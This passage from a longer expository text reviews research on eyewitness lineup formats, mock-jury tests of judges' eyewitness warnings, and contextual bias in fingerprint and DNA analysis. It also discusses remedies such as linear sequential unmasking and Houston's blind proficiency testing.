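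Mickes and colleagues ran three experiments with this method and concluded that sequential lineups appeared inferior. But only one of the three showed a clear advantage for simultaneous lineups, so the paper's argument about measurement was stronger than its new evidence about lineups.

The ROC argument also assumes that police and prosecutors will apply the stricter cutoff. Procedure A's identification rates are 50% for guilty suspects and 5% for innocent ones only if hesitant identifications are disregarded. If police and prosecutors take every identification to court, the false identification rate under A is still 10%, and procedure B protects innocent suspects better.

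### The objection about filler choices

Wells, Laura Smalarz, Andrew Smith and others objected that ROC analysis mishandles filler choices. In an example from Wixted and Mickes, the culprit is absent from the lineup, and 6% of witnesses pick the innocent suspect, 30% pick a filler and 64% pick nobody. ROC analysis counts only the 6% as false identifications, although 36% of the witnesses accused an innocent person. One procedure may therefore have a higher curve than another because more of its witnesses' mistaken choices fall on fillers, even if their memories are no better.

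Wixted and Mickes reply that how well a witness's memory separates the culprit from other people is a different question from how well a procedure sorts guilty suspects from innocent ones. Researchers can estimate the first only through a theoretical model, but they can read the second directly from the ROC curve. A police force choosing a procedure should care about the second. This seems right, since fillers are there to absorb witnesses' mistakes. But filler choices still do harm, because a truthful witness who picks a filler loses credibility if the police later find the real culprit.

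A sequential lineup that stops at the witness's first yes can produce a lower ROC curve than a simultaneous lineup, even when there is no difference in memory. Kaesler and colleagues (2020) built separate models of the two procedures. In both, each face seems familiar to some degree, and the culprit's face tends to seem more familiar. In the simultaneous model, the witness considers the most familiar face and picks it if its familiarity passes a threshold. In the sequential model, the witness picks the first face that passes the threshold, and so may never see a better match later in the lineup.

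Models fitted to a large set of earlier studies, a new experiment and eight recent ones indicated that witnesses who viewed lineup members one at a time needed a stronger sense of familiarity before choosing someone than witnesses who viewed them all at once. Witnesses' ability to distinguish culprits from other people by memory was about the same in both formats, although the analysis could not rule out a small advantage for simultaneous lineups.

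Police usually show all the photographs even after the witness says yes, so experiments that stop at the first yes test a procedure that few forces use. The large experiment by Ayala and colleagues did not use this stopping rule. Witnesses identified 64% of guilty suspects in simultaneous lineups and 56% in sequential ones, while the estimated rate for innocent suspects was 7% in both formats. Both the ratio and the ROC curve favor the simultaneous format in this experiment.

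### Trials with real witnesses

In 2006, Illinois reported on a pilot in Chicago, Evanston and Joliet that compared 319 simultaneous lineups with 229 sequential ones. Witnesses picked the suspect in 60% of the simultaneous lineups and about 45% of the sequential ones, and picked a filler in about 3% and 9%, respectively. On these figures, the traditional simultaneous format did better on both measures.

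But the pilot's sequential lineups were also blind, whereas the simultaneous ones could be run by detectives who knew who the suspect was. Such a detective can steer a witness away from a filler, or treat a hesitant filler choice as no choice. The 3% rate of filler choices in the pilot's simultaneous lineups supports this explanation, because witnesses picked fillers 18% and 26% of the time in later trials with blind simultaneous lineups. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence about sequential presentation, though it may be good evidence for blind administration.

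The American Judicature Society, a court-reform organisation, sponsored a better test. *A Test of the Simultaneous vs. Sequential Lineup Methods*, by Wells, Steblay and Dysart, reported the first results, and the full article followed in 2015. In four police jurisdictions, the researchers randomly assigned 494 people who had witnessed real crimes to a simultaneous or sequential lineup. Laptops gave the instructions, shuffled the photographs and logged every answer, and the officer present did not know who the suspect was. Sequential witnesses saw every photograph, even after identifying someone, and could ask to see the set again.

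Palo Alto University's summary, *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous*, reports that witnesses picked the suspect in 25% of lineups, with no significant difference between formats. They picked fillers, whom the police knew to be innocent, significantly less often in sequential lineups (11%) than in simultaneous ones (18%). Witnesses who identified nobody were more likely to say they were not sure, rather than reject the whole lineup, in sequential lineups (47%) than in simultaneous ones (19%). Across both formats, 36% of the witnesses who made a choice picked a filler.

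Wells and colleagues argued that a lineup format that leads witnesses to choose more fillers must also put innocent suspects at greater risk. That is reasonable if the lineups are fair, because an innocent suspect is then as likely to be chosen as any filler. But filler choices cannot show which format leads witnesses to identify more guilty suspects.

Karen Amendola and John Wixted tried to fill this gap with data from one of the sites, Austin, Texas. They used experts' ratings of the other evidence against each suspect as a stand-in for guilt, and concluded that simultaneous lineups had done at least as well as sequential ones and probably better. The 2017 Yates memo cites their work as research favouring the simultaneous format. Steblay, Dysart and Wells objected that the reanalysis relied on a subsample of 52 that did not represent the whole trial. A few different outcomes could have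 changed the result, because the subsample was so small and was split between two formats.

A deeper problem is that the other evidence used to establish guilt may not be independent of the lineup, and a larger sample would not solve this. An expert who rated the case against Hallam would have counted the witness's choice as correct because of a confession and a fingerprint match that her choice had helped to produce.

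A third trial took place in Houston, where the criminologist William Wells (not Gary Wells) studied 348 blind lineups in robbery cases. Wixted and Mickes reprint the raw counts in their 2025 paper, allowing a comparison with the four-site trial. The last column of the table gives a rough upper limit on wrong identifications. It assumes that each lineup has five fillers and that the suspect does not stand out, so an innocent suspect should attract one-fifth as many choices as the fillers together. The figure is an upper limit because some filler choices come from lineups in which the suspect is guilty.

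| Trial and format | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Largest likely share of suspect choices that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites, simultaneous | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Four sites, sequential | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Houston, simultaneous | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Houston, sequential | 29% | 35% | 24% |

Which lineup format looks safer depends on which trial is cited. Sequential lineups produced fewer filler choices in the four-site trial and more in Houston, although the Houston difference is small enough that it could be chance.

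Confidence made a much larger difference than format. In Houston, witnesses with high confidence picked 71 suspects and 17 fillers, while those with low confidence picked 15 suspects and 54 fillers. By the same rough calculation, at most about 5% of the high-confidence suspect choices were wrong, but up to 72% of the low-confidence ones may have been.

### Estimating guilt when nobody knows it

Wixted and Mickes used a model to estimate how many of the Houston suspects were guilty. The model works like Kaesler and colleagues' model of simultaneous lineups, with higher familiarity thresholds for more confident choices. A guilty suspect should attract many confident choices, while an innocent one should attract the same mixture of confidence levels as a filler. The mixture observed for suspects therefore indicates how many were guilty and how many were innocent.

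The model's best estimate was that 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, so 65% of the suspects were innocent. It also estimated that simultaneous lineups were better at separating guilty from innocent suspects. By its estimates, high-confidence identifications are about 97% accurate if half the suspects are guilty and about 95% accurate if only 35% are.

Wixted and Mickes tested the method on the Ayala data, where they knew who was guilty, without giving the model that information. The model estimated that the culprit was in 45% of the simultaneous lineups (the true figure was 50%) and 60% of the sequential ones (the true figure was 61%).

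Critics, including Steblay and Gary Wells, suspect that innocent people in the Houston lineups stood out. Wixted and Mickes answer that 48 people given only the witness's description picked out the suspect no more often than chance would predict. They also fitted a version of the model that allowed for bias against innocent suspects and found none.

That is decent evidence that the lineups were fair on the whole. It is less reassuring about an innocent person who became a suspect because he resembled the culprit, for instance after someone thought he looked like the man in a published photograph. He may match the witness's memory in ways that her description didn't capture and the fillers don't share. A confident, honest witness could then pick him from a lineup that passes every test of fairness.

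If the 35% estimate is roughly right, police could prevent many errors before any lineup. Of 1,000 suspects, 650 would be innocent, and at the 7% rate in the Ayala experiment, witnesses would identify about 45 of them. Requiring some real evidence before putting a person in a lineup would reduce that number without changing the lineup itself. It would also keep some guilty suspects out of lineups, at least until detectives found more evidence.

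### Common ground and current rules

Gary Wells and Wixted have taken opposite sides in the ROC dispute, but they have written together on eyewitness confidence and both signed a set of recommendations in 2020. Both sides agree that a lineup should contain one suspect and at least five fillers who fit the description, that the officer running it should not know who the suspect is and should give the warning, and that police should record the witness's confidence immediately. They also agree that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, because at a second viewing the witness may only be recognizing the face from the first.

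Official guidance in the United States mostly no longer favors one format over the other. Yates took no position in 2017, and the International Association of Chiefs of Police accepted both in its 2020 model policy. Local policies vary. *Eyewitness Identification of Suspects* (2025), a policy in force since December 2025, treats both formats as valid. The Minneapolis Police Department's *Eyewitness Identification* forbids simultaneous lineups, and *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (2025), in force in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, since May 2026, also requires the sequential format. Both Minnesota policies require blind or blinded administration, which has much better support than the sequential format.

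Practice has moved towards sequential lineups while the evidence for them has weakened. *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of American agencies surveyed in 2020 used the sequential format, 24% the simultaneous one and 13% either. About two-thirds did not know that recent research had found no sequential advantage. Only 187 agencies replied, 22% of those approached, so the percentages are approximate. If the Ayala results carry over to real cases, agencies using sequential lineups are losing identifications of guilty suspects without protecting innocent ones. The four-site trial gives some reason to doubt that, so forcing them all to switch back would be premature.

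In the survey, 84% of agencies that used photo lineups collected confidence statements, but more than half of those surveyed did not know that a witness's initial confidence strongly predicts accuracy. Amendola (2026), in *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement*, urges police to take the statement immediately, write it down word for word and give the witness no feedback. She recommends the same for showups, which she thinks police can run reliably with proper safeguards. A laboratory experiment with 229 people by Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, partly supports her. In live showups, identifications that were both fast and confident were more likely to be correct. But *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, published in 2025, still recommends lineups over showups, because speed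 separated correct from false identifications much better in lineups. A showup also has no fillers, so police cannot detect a guess from a witness choosing someone they know is innocent.

Northern Ireland has stricter rules on most of these points. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Code of Practice for the identification of persons by police officers* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, requires video lineups to be run by an officer who is not directly involved in the case. The suspect appears with at least eight other people, so a witness who guesses at random will pick him at most one time in nine. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may or may not appear, and does not ask for a decision until the witness has seen the whole set at least twice. A video recording with sound must capture everything anyone says to the witness, which would have preserved the remark about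 number four in Hallam's case. However, the code's instructions for video lineups do not tell the officer to ask how sure the witness is, so a court would have to judge that from whatever the witness happened to say on the recording.

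## Mock-jury experiments on judges' warnings

A good record of a lineup helps a defendant only if jurors can interpret it correctly, and many people misunderstand memory. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, cite an American survey of 1,500 people in which 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera. None of the experts surveyed agreed. Helm and Chen also report that 995 of the 3,676 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations in May 2025 involved a mistaken identification.

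Judges try to correct jurors' mistaken beliefs about evidence with a cautionary instruction, a warning that a certain kind of evidence is less reliable than it looks. To use the warning, jurors have to believe it even if the witness impressed them, and then work out how far it applies to that witness.

### The English and American instructions

The English warning comes from *R v Turnbull* (1977), a Court of Appeal decision on cases that depend wholly or substantially on a disputed identification. The judge must tell jurors that they need special caution and explain why, mentioning that a mistaken witness can be convincing and that several witnesses can all be mistaken. The judge then directs them to the circumstances of the identification: how long the witness saw the person, from how far away and in what light, whether anything blocked the view, whether the witness already knew the person,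 how much time passed before the identification, and whether the witness's first description fits the accused. The judge must also point out specific weaknesses in the evidence. In *R v Fergus* (1993), the court held that referring jurors to what the defence lawyer said about those weaknesses is not enough.

Under the Turnbull guidelines, a judge must withdraw the case from the jury and direct an acquittal if the identification is poor, for example because the witness caught only a fleeting glance, and no other evidence supports it. According to *Regina v Flemming* (1986), judges normally decide this when the prosecution finishes its case or after all the evidence. In the Turnbull court's example, a witness glimpses a bag-snatcher's face, sees him enter a house and later picks out the accused. The judge would have to withdraw the case on that evidence alone, but not if there was also evidence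 that the house belonged to the accused's father.

This rule would probably not have helped Hallam. The woman across the road saw a running man on a winter evening, so a judge might well have called her identification poor. But the confession and the fingerprint both appear to support it. A judge who did not know that her identification had led to both would have left the case to the jury, and would have had to tell jurors that the confession and the fingerprint could support her evidence.

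The most common American warning about eyewitness identification comes from *United States v. Telfaire* (1972), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a robbery conviction based on the victim's word alone. Under the model instruction attached to the ruling, the judge tells jurors that an identification only expresses the witness's belief or impression. The judge also tells them to consider how well the witness could see the offender, whether the identification came from the witness's own memory or from the way police presented the defendant, and whether the witness had earlier failed to identify him. Chief Judge Bazelon also wanted jurors to hear that people find it harder to identify members of another race, but Judge Leventhal thought the data were too limited.

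Neither the Telfaire court nor the Fourth Circuit in *United States of America v. Albert Junior Holley* (1974) added a duty to stop weak cases. The Fourth Circuit adopted the Telfaire rule but said it was settled that one person's identification can support a guilty verdict.

New Jersey's Supreme Court called for a much more detailed warning in *State v. Henderson* in 2011, and the state's courts announced the new wording the next year in *Eyewitness Identification (State v. Henderson)* (New Jersey Courts, 2012). In the version set out in New Jersey Courts' *Identification* (2020), the judge explains that memory is not like a video recording and then covers the factors that matter in the case. These include stress, the presence of a weapon, distance, lighting, a difference in race, the choice of fillers and whether the lineup was blind. If police did not record the lineup, the judge tells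 jurors that they may take this into account. In one case published by New Jersey Courts, appeal judges threw out convictions because the trial judge had left out critical parts of the instruction.

The New Jersey instruction is questionable on witness confidence. The judge mentions that some research has linked high confidence to accuracy, but calls confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". That is reasonable for the certainty a witness expresses at trial, but it conflicts with much of the newer research on confidence recorded at the first lineup.

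### Sensitivity and general scepticism

A warning works if it increases jurors' sensitivity, meaning that they convict less often when the identification is weak but not when it is strong. If they convict less often in both cases, the warning has caused general scepticism. These invented conviction rates show the difference.

| | Weak identification | Strong identification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
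| No warning | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Warning that produces sensitivity | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Warning that produces general scepticism | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

Both warnings sharply reduce convictions on weak evidence, so an experiment that used only a weak identification could not show the difference between them. General scepticism has the same effect as a higher threshold for conviction, so it also leads jurors to acquit guilty people.

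### What happened to verdicts

*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) is the fullest published test of the New Jersey instruction. In the experiment, 335 American adults each watched one of four versions of a filmed murder trial, lasting 30 to 40 minutes, in which the case depended on one eyewitness. The versions paired strong or weak identification evidence with one of two jury instructions. In the strong case, the officer running the lineup did not know who the suspect was, showed the witness eight photographs and warned that the culprit might be absent. In the weak case, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed only five photographs, gave no such warning and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a short one modelled on Florida's, which did not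 mention the flaws of memory or of lineups.

The table shows their results beside those of two other experiments they describe. Greene tested the Telfaire instruction. Pawlenko and colleagues had 293 students read about a murder trial. Some first saw a 24-slide lesson on judging eyewitnesses, and the others received standard instructions.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Convicted, weak identification | Convicted, strong identification |
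|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No eyewitness instruction | 3% | 41% |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 3% | 7% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Short standard instruction | 23% | 26% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slide lesson | 16% | 55% |

Greene's result is the worst for warnings. Mock jurors distinguished sharply between the two identifications without the instruction, but hardly at all with it. A simplified version of the Telfaire instruction also made jurors sceptical without making them more sensitive to the quality of the identification, while Cutler, Dexter and Penrod found that the original had no effect.

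The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by 14 percentage points in both weak and strong cases, which indicates general scepticism. However, each group had only 80 to 88 people, so by a rough calculation the instruction could have widened or narrowed the gap between weak and strong cases by as much as 16 points without the experiment reliably detecting it. The experiment therefore rules out a very large gain in sensitivity, such as the one in Pawlenko's study, but not a modest one.

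Later experiments did not find that gain either. In *Henderson Instructions*, Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested 468 adults, varying how well the witness had seen the offender, how well police had run the identification, and which instruction the adults heard. The New Jersey instruction made people more sceptical of the identification in general but did not change their verdicts. In *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017) found that no version of the instruction affected verdicts. Their 452 mock jurors already convicted less often when police had run the identification badly, but they ignored how well the witness had seen the offender, even when they heard an instruction or expert testimony. The experiment had 20 versions of the trial, with about 23 people in each, so it too could have missed a modest effect.

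*Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* (Jones and Penrod, 2018) found that a rewritten Henderson instruction made mock jurors more sensitive to the conditions in which the witness had seen the offender, while the original had no effect. The dissertation behind this work, *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification* (Jones, 2015), borrowed features from Pawlenko's lesson. The new instruction was shorter and more general, and it prompted jurors to think about how each factor affects accuracy. But the benefit may be limited to extreme cases. In two experiments published in 2020, Jones, Bergold and Penrod tested eight factors one at a time, and neither the factors nor the instructions influenced jurors. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors to make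 the identification very good or very bad.

### Judging real witnesses

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the testimony and decided what counted as strong. A harder test is whether warnings help people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence* (2020) tested the instructions used in the Australian state of Victoria and found that they did not help. Its Bayesian analysis could measure support for there being no effect, which is more informative than failing to find one. Suggestive lineup procedures made people worse at judging witnesses, and the instructions did not correct this.

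Helm and Chen ran a similar test with members of the American public. Their witnesses had watched a video of a laptop theft and tried to pick the thief from a six-person lineup about five minutes later. Each participant judged four identifications, two correct and two false, without knowing how many of each there were. Some first read a warning, much like Turnbull's, that an honest and convincing witness may be wrong. Others read that under fair conditions witnesses are right about 65% of the time with low confidence, 75% with moderate confidence and 95% with high confidence. A third group read neither.

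Participants tended to believe the witnesses too readily, and there was no evidence that either instruction helped. The result for the figures is more disappointing, because they provided a usable rule based on newer research. People judged more accurately when they relied on what the witness had said than when they drew inferences from the amount of detail or the witness's manner.

### Warnings about confessions and misinformation

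Judges also warn juries about confessions. One model direction in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024) covers suspects whom police interviewed without reminding them of their right to silence. Jurors may rely on what the suspect said only if they are sure it was true and relying on it would be fair. This would do little to protect against a false confession like Hallam's, because jurors would have been sure it was true after hearing about the knife and the till drawer. Jurors given a short warning are also unlikely to do better than the judges in the experiment who recognised a coerced confession and still convicted more often.

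Some warnings fail because people barely notice them. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* tested a judge's warning about misinformation and found no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned the warning when asked to summarise the judge's instructions, and 25% did not remember it even when asked about it directly.

### Experts and the power to stop a case

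Expert witnesses can explain memory at greater length than a judge usually does, and the other side can cross-examine them. But their testimony, too, mostly produces general scepticism. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a summary of 12 experiments from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of them, but made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the identification in only 2 of the 8 that could measure this. In the 2017 experiment by Jones and colleagues, expert testimony reduced convictions whatever the quality of the identification.

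The effect may depend on who gives the information. Papailiou and colleagues describe work by Cutler and others in which an expert called by one side increased jurors' sensitivity, while a neutral expert, such as one appointed by the court, produced only scepticism. One explanation is that people examine a partisan's claims closely but accept a trusted source's at face value. Jurors may therefore take a judge's long warning as a hint that this witness is wrong. If so, the judge's authority makes the warning more powerful, but it leads jurors to doubt accurate witnesses as well as mistaken ones.

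A judge who stops a weak case avoids this problem, because strong cases continue undamaged by a warning. This protection depends on the judge recognising when an identification is weak. *Evaluating witness testimony* notes that judges are not memory experts, and cites an English murder trial that went ahead on eyewitness evidence the Court of Appeal later described as "never very satisfactory". The court quashed the conviction in 2012, seven years after the trial.

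Papailiou and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the judge reads the lineup warning only if police ran the lineup badly. In their experiment, this would have produced conviction rates of 9% for the weak identification and 26% for the strong one, a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 3. But the wider gap would come from the judge's choice of when to give the warning, since jurors would be no better at telling the two identifications apart.

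### Wording, timing and realism

These experiments do not rule out an effective warning. Helm and Chen note that the instructions that have increased sensitivity to scripted testimony all taught jurors how to assess a witness, whereas the Turnbull, Telfaire and Henderson instructions mostly warn them. Pawlenko's lesson even seems to have raised convictions when the evidence was strong. However, the students saw it before the trial materials and apparently thought it came from the researchers, so it might work less well coming from a judge.

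Judges usually give the Turnbull warning after the evidence, which may be too late. *Evaluating witness testimony* argues from the story model that jurors need to know about unreliable evidence while they are still building their story. This is plausible, but earlier timing is not enough by itself. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, some mock jurors heard the New Jersey instruction before the evidence, and their verdicts were no more sensitive.

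Deliberation might also help, since one juror who understood the warning could explain it to the rest. Slides from the National Academies list one study in which deliberation did not improve jurors' use of instructions and another in which it helped somewhat. The mock jurors in the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues did not deliberate. They were each paid two dollars to watch the trial alone online, and most voted to acquit whichever instruction they heard.

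The instruction's effect may also depend on the length of the trial. Papailiou and colleagues report that the New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, or 43% of their mock trial. It would take up 1% of a trial with 25 hours of proceedings. Real jurors may therefore be less likely than mock jurors to dismiss a good witness because of the instruction, but they may also pay it less attention when the witness is bad.

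## Experiments and blind tests in crime laboratories

Laboratory analysis of fingerprints and DNA is an independent check on eyewitnesses and confessions only if the examiner does not know what the witness or suspect has said. Hallam's fingerprint examiner had this information, so the fingerprint evidence was not an independent check.

### How knowledge of a suspect affects a comparison

When a fingerprint is clear, outside information makes little difference. In a smudged print, a short dark line could be the end of a ridge or a speck of dirt. An examiner who has just studied the suspect's print may see that print's features in the smudge and dismiss whatever doesn't fit.

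DNA analysts can use the same circular reasoning when a sample mixes DNA from several people. Some peaks on the test's chart represent alleles, the genetic variants that distinguish people, and others are artefacts of the test. An allele in the sample can also fail to show up as a peak. An analyst who has the suspect's profile may accept a doubtful peak because the suspect carries that allele, and blame a missing peak on the test. *DNA and the law in Italy*, a discussion of the DNA evidence in the Perugia murder case, therefore argues that analysts must decide which peaks are real without referring to the suspect's profile.

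A confession can make an examiner accept a weaker resemblance as a match, even though it contains no information about fingerprint ridges or DNA peaks. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who unconsciously lowers the threshold for a match after seeing photographs of mutilated victims. Results from another laboratory can also sway an examiner. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites research in which knowing a DNA result affected the evaluation of a fingerprint.

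### Experiments with fingerprint and DNA examiners

In 2006, Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave six fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had judged before. For some pairs, they told the experts that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. According to *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues, 2008) and the exchange of letters that followed, the experts changed their judgments on 5 of 24 pairs they had earlier called matches, calling 4 exclusions and 1 undecidable. Of 24 earlier exclusions, they changed 1 to a match.

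Six of the 48 judgments changed, or 12.5%. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports 17%, which excludes the judgments made without such news. The small difference between the two figures suggests that some of the changes were ordinary inconsistency.

Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, pointed out that most of the changes would have helped the suspect. Krane and colleagues replied that one false match in 48 is still an error rate of about 2%, high enough to justify precautions. Only the 24 earlier exclusions could have become new matches, so the rate would be closer to 4%, but one event is too little evidence for any estimate.

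*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) reports an experiment based on a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law did not allow this testimony without corroboration. The original analysts, who knew about the case, concluded that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor to a DNA mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA charts to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

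The 17 analysts worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines, so their disagreement is good evidence that reading a mixture involves judgment. The evidence that the story biased the original analysts is weaker, because no comparable group received the charts with the story, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. Also, nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the mixture. If knowledge of the plea deal influenced the original result, the finding the court accepted as corroboration partly depended on the testimony it was meant to support.

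Dror and Hampikian cite earlier work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which laboratories analysed identical data but calculated match statistics from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in about 1.2 quadrillion. Laboratories have since changed how they interpret DNA mixtures. According to *DNAmix 2021*, nearly all such studies predate software that calculates how well different combinations of contributors explain the peaks in a DNA profile. The software significantly changes the interpretation, so the 2011 result may not describe current practice.

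Other experiments have found the same effect, though not all of them have. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias, across 14 forensic disciplines. Ostrum cites two studies that did not find it, one of 48 forensic science students examining fingerprints and one of 180 mental health experts assessing insanity claims. Confirmation bias seems to affect how people judge ambiguous evidence, but these experiments cannot measure how often it changes the outcome of a real case.

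### Linear sequential unmasking

Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy for DNA laboratories in 2008, after a meeting in Washington the previous December. Dror, William Thompson and others published a broader version in 2015 under the name linear sequential unmasking. For Hallam's fingerprint, it would work like this:

1. The examiner receives the print from the drawer, without Hallam's print, and marks the features visible in it.
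2. The examiner records those features and how confident they are in each one.
3. Only then does the examiner see Hallam's print and compare the two.
4. If the comparison changes the examiner's reading of the drawer print, the examiner logs the change and leaves the original record intact.

The procedure allows some changes because a second look can reveal a real feature that the examiner missed. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* quotes the 2015 definition, which calls for a "balanced restriction" on such changes. The defence can also use the log to ask why the examiner recorded a ridge ending only after seeing Hallam's print.

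DNA mixtures need more steps. In the 2008 protocol, the analyst first lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed and judges whether any alleles are missing. The analyst also records which alleles would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, which helps to isolate the unknown contributor's alleles. The laboratory then calculates what proportion of the population would match. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after this calculation, so that it cannot influence the result.

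Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 for forensic work that does not involve comparing two samples. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should examine the evidence itself first, then receive other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before reading anything about the death. Dror applies this to detectives too, who should watch camera footage before they read witness statements.

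Changing the order does not deal with information the examiner never needs, such as Hallam's confession. Krane and colleagues give that task to a case manager, a qualified person who reads the file, decides what to test and how, and passes on only what the examiner needs. If blood is on a fabric that needs a special extraction method, the case manager can arrange that without mentioning who has confessed. Krane and colleagues also suggest an information firewall, because a case manager could accidentally reveal something.

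### Evidence that it works, and examiners' objections

Direct tests of the procedure are scarce. The closest in the exchange of letters is a 1984 experiment by Larry Miller with 12 people trained in document examination, four of whom had qualified as experts in court. All 12 compared signatures on three forged checks with known handwriting. Six of them received potentially biasing information and writing from one suspect. Four of these six wrongly identified him as the forger, one was undecided, and one correctly excluded him. The other six received no case information and writing from three suspects, and all correctly excluded all three.

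The difference is large, but each group had only six people, and Miller changed two things at once. The extra suspects, who work rather like the fillers in a lineup, may have helped as much as the lack of information. The experiment also did not test whether recording the features of the trace first makes a difference. Dror and Hampikian's study did not test that either, because its 17 analysts received the suspects' profiles together with the mixture.

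The biologist Jeffrey Wells objected in 2009 that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new procedure helped. Ostrum wanted more research before any reform, in case the remedy caused worse problems. Krane and colleagues answered that susceptibility to expectations is universal, and that those who deny its importance in criminal cases should have to prove their point. Their argument justifies a precaution that takes little effort, but Wells was right that laboratories should measure the results.

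Some examiners also argue that context makes their conclusions more accurate. A confession is evidence of guilt, but weighing it is the jury's task, and jurors will hear about it anyway. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers examiners' thresholds and can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

Suppose half of the suspects are guilty, and a careful examiner declares a match for 70% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. About 1.4% of the matches are then wrong. If learning that suspects have confessed leads the examiner to declare a match for 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent, about 5.9% of the matches are wrong. The examiner catches more guilty people, but jurors who give each match the same weight as before will overrate it.

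The remaining objection is that the procedure takes time. Krane and colleagues say it costs virtually nothing, and that DNA analysts already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when they search a database for an unknown offender. Reordering the work probably is cheap, but providing a case manager is not, especially in a small laboratory. Texas has only 72 licensed firearms examiners, and a new one needs about two years of training, so taking an experienced examiner off casework to act as case manager could lengthen the wait for results.

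### Blind tests in Houston

American laboratories need regular proficiency tests for accreditation, but examiners usually know when they are taking one. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate accuracy, because people can behave differently when they know someone is testing them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which handles evidence for the city's police, began slipping tests into ordinary casework in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that the centre first studied how real evidence arrives in each section so that its quality staff could imitate it. Because the staff make the test evidence, they know the right answer.

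By September 2025 the centre had submitted 4,078 blind cases, according to its *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). Making the evidence took about 5,000 hours, a little over an hour per case. The tests helped confirm a manufacturing fault in supplies from the company Qiagen. The *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) report 362 blind cases for 2025, up from 350 in 2024. The centre completes about 22,000 requests a year, so blind cases make up under 2% of its work. Staff also reported 194 departures from required standards or procedures in 2025, but the minutes do not attribute these to blind testing.

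The blind tests are concentrated where examiners use the least judgment. *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the papers for the centre's May meeting, lists monthly goals of 12 blind cases in toxicology and 7 in seized drugs, where instruments do much of the analysis. The goals for firearms and fingerprints total only 5. In March and April 2026 the centre completed no blind fingerprint comparisons, though it completed two blind verifications by second examiners.

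Firearms results show why the judgment-based fields need more tests. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners completed 51 blind cases involving 570 determinations, and the centre rated none unsatisfactory. But where the right answer was a definite match or exclusion, examiners called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive. An inconclusive result can deprive an innocent suspect of evidence that would clear him, though it does not falsely link him to a gun. Krane and colleagues add that a persistent prosecutor can recast "inconclusive" as "cannot exclude" in front of a jury.

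Blind tests reveal contextual bias only if the mock case includes a misleading story. They are better suited to finding careless work and faulty methods. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* urges other laboratories to adopt blind testing and suggests making it part of accreditation. It acknowledges that some have no separate quality division to run the tests.

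### Laboratories independent of the police

In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended removing public crime laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. Its report, quoted by Krane and colleagues, warned that forensic scientists who work for those agencies "are subject to a general risk of bias". Police or prosecutors still control many laboratories.

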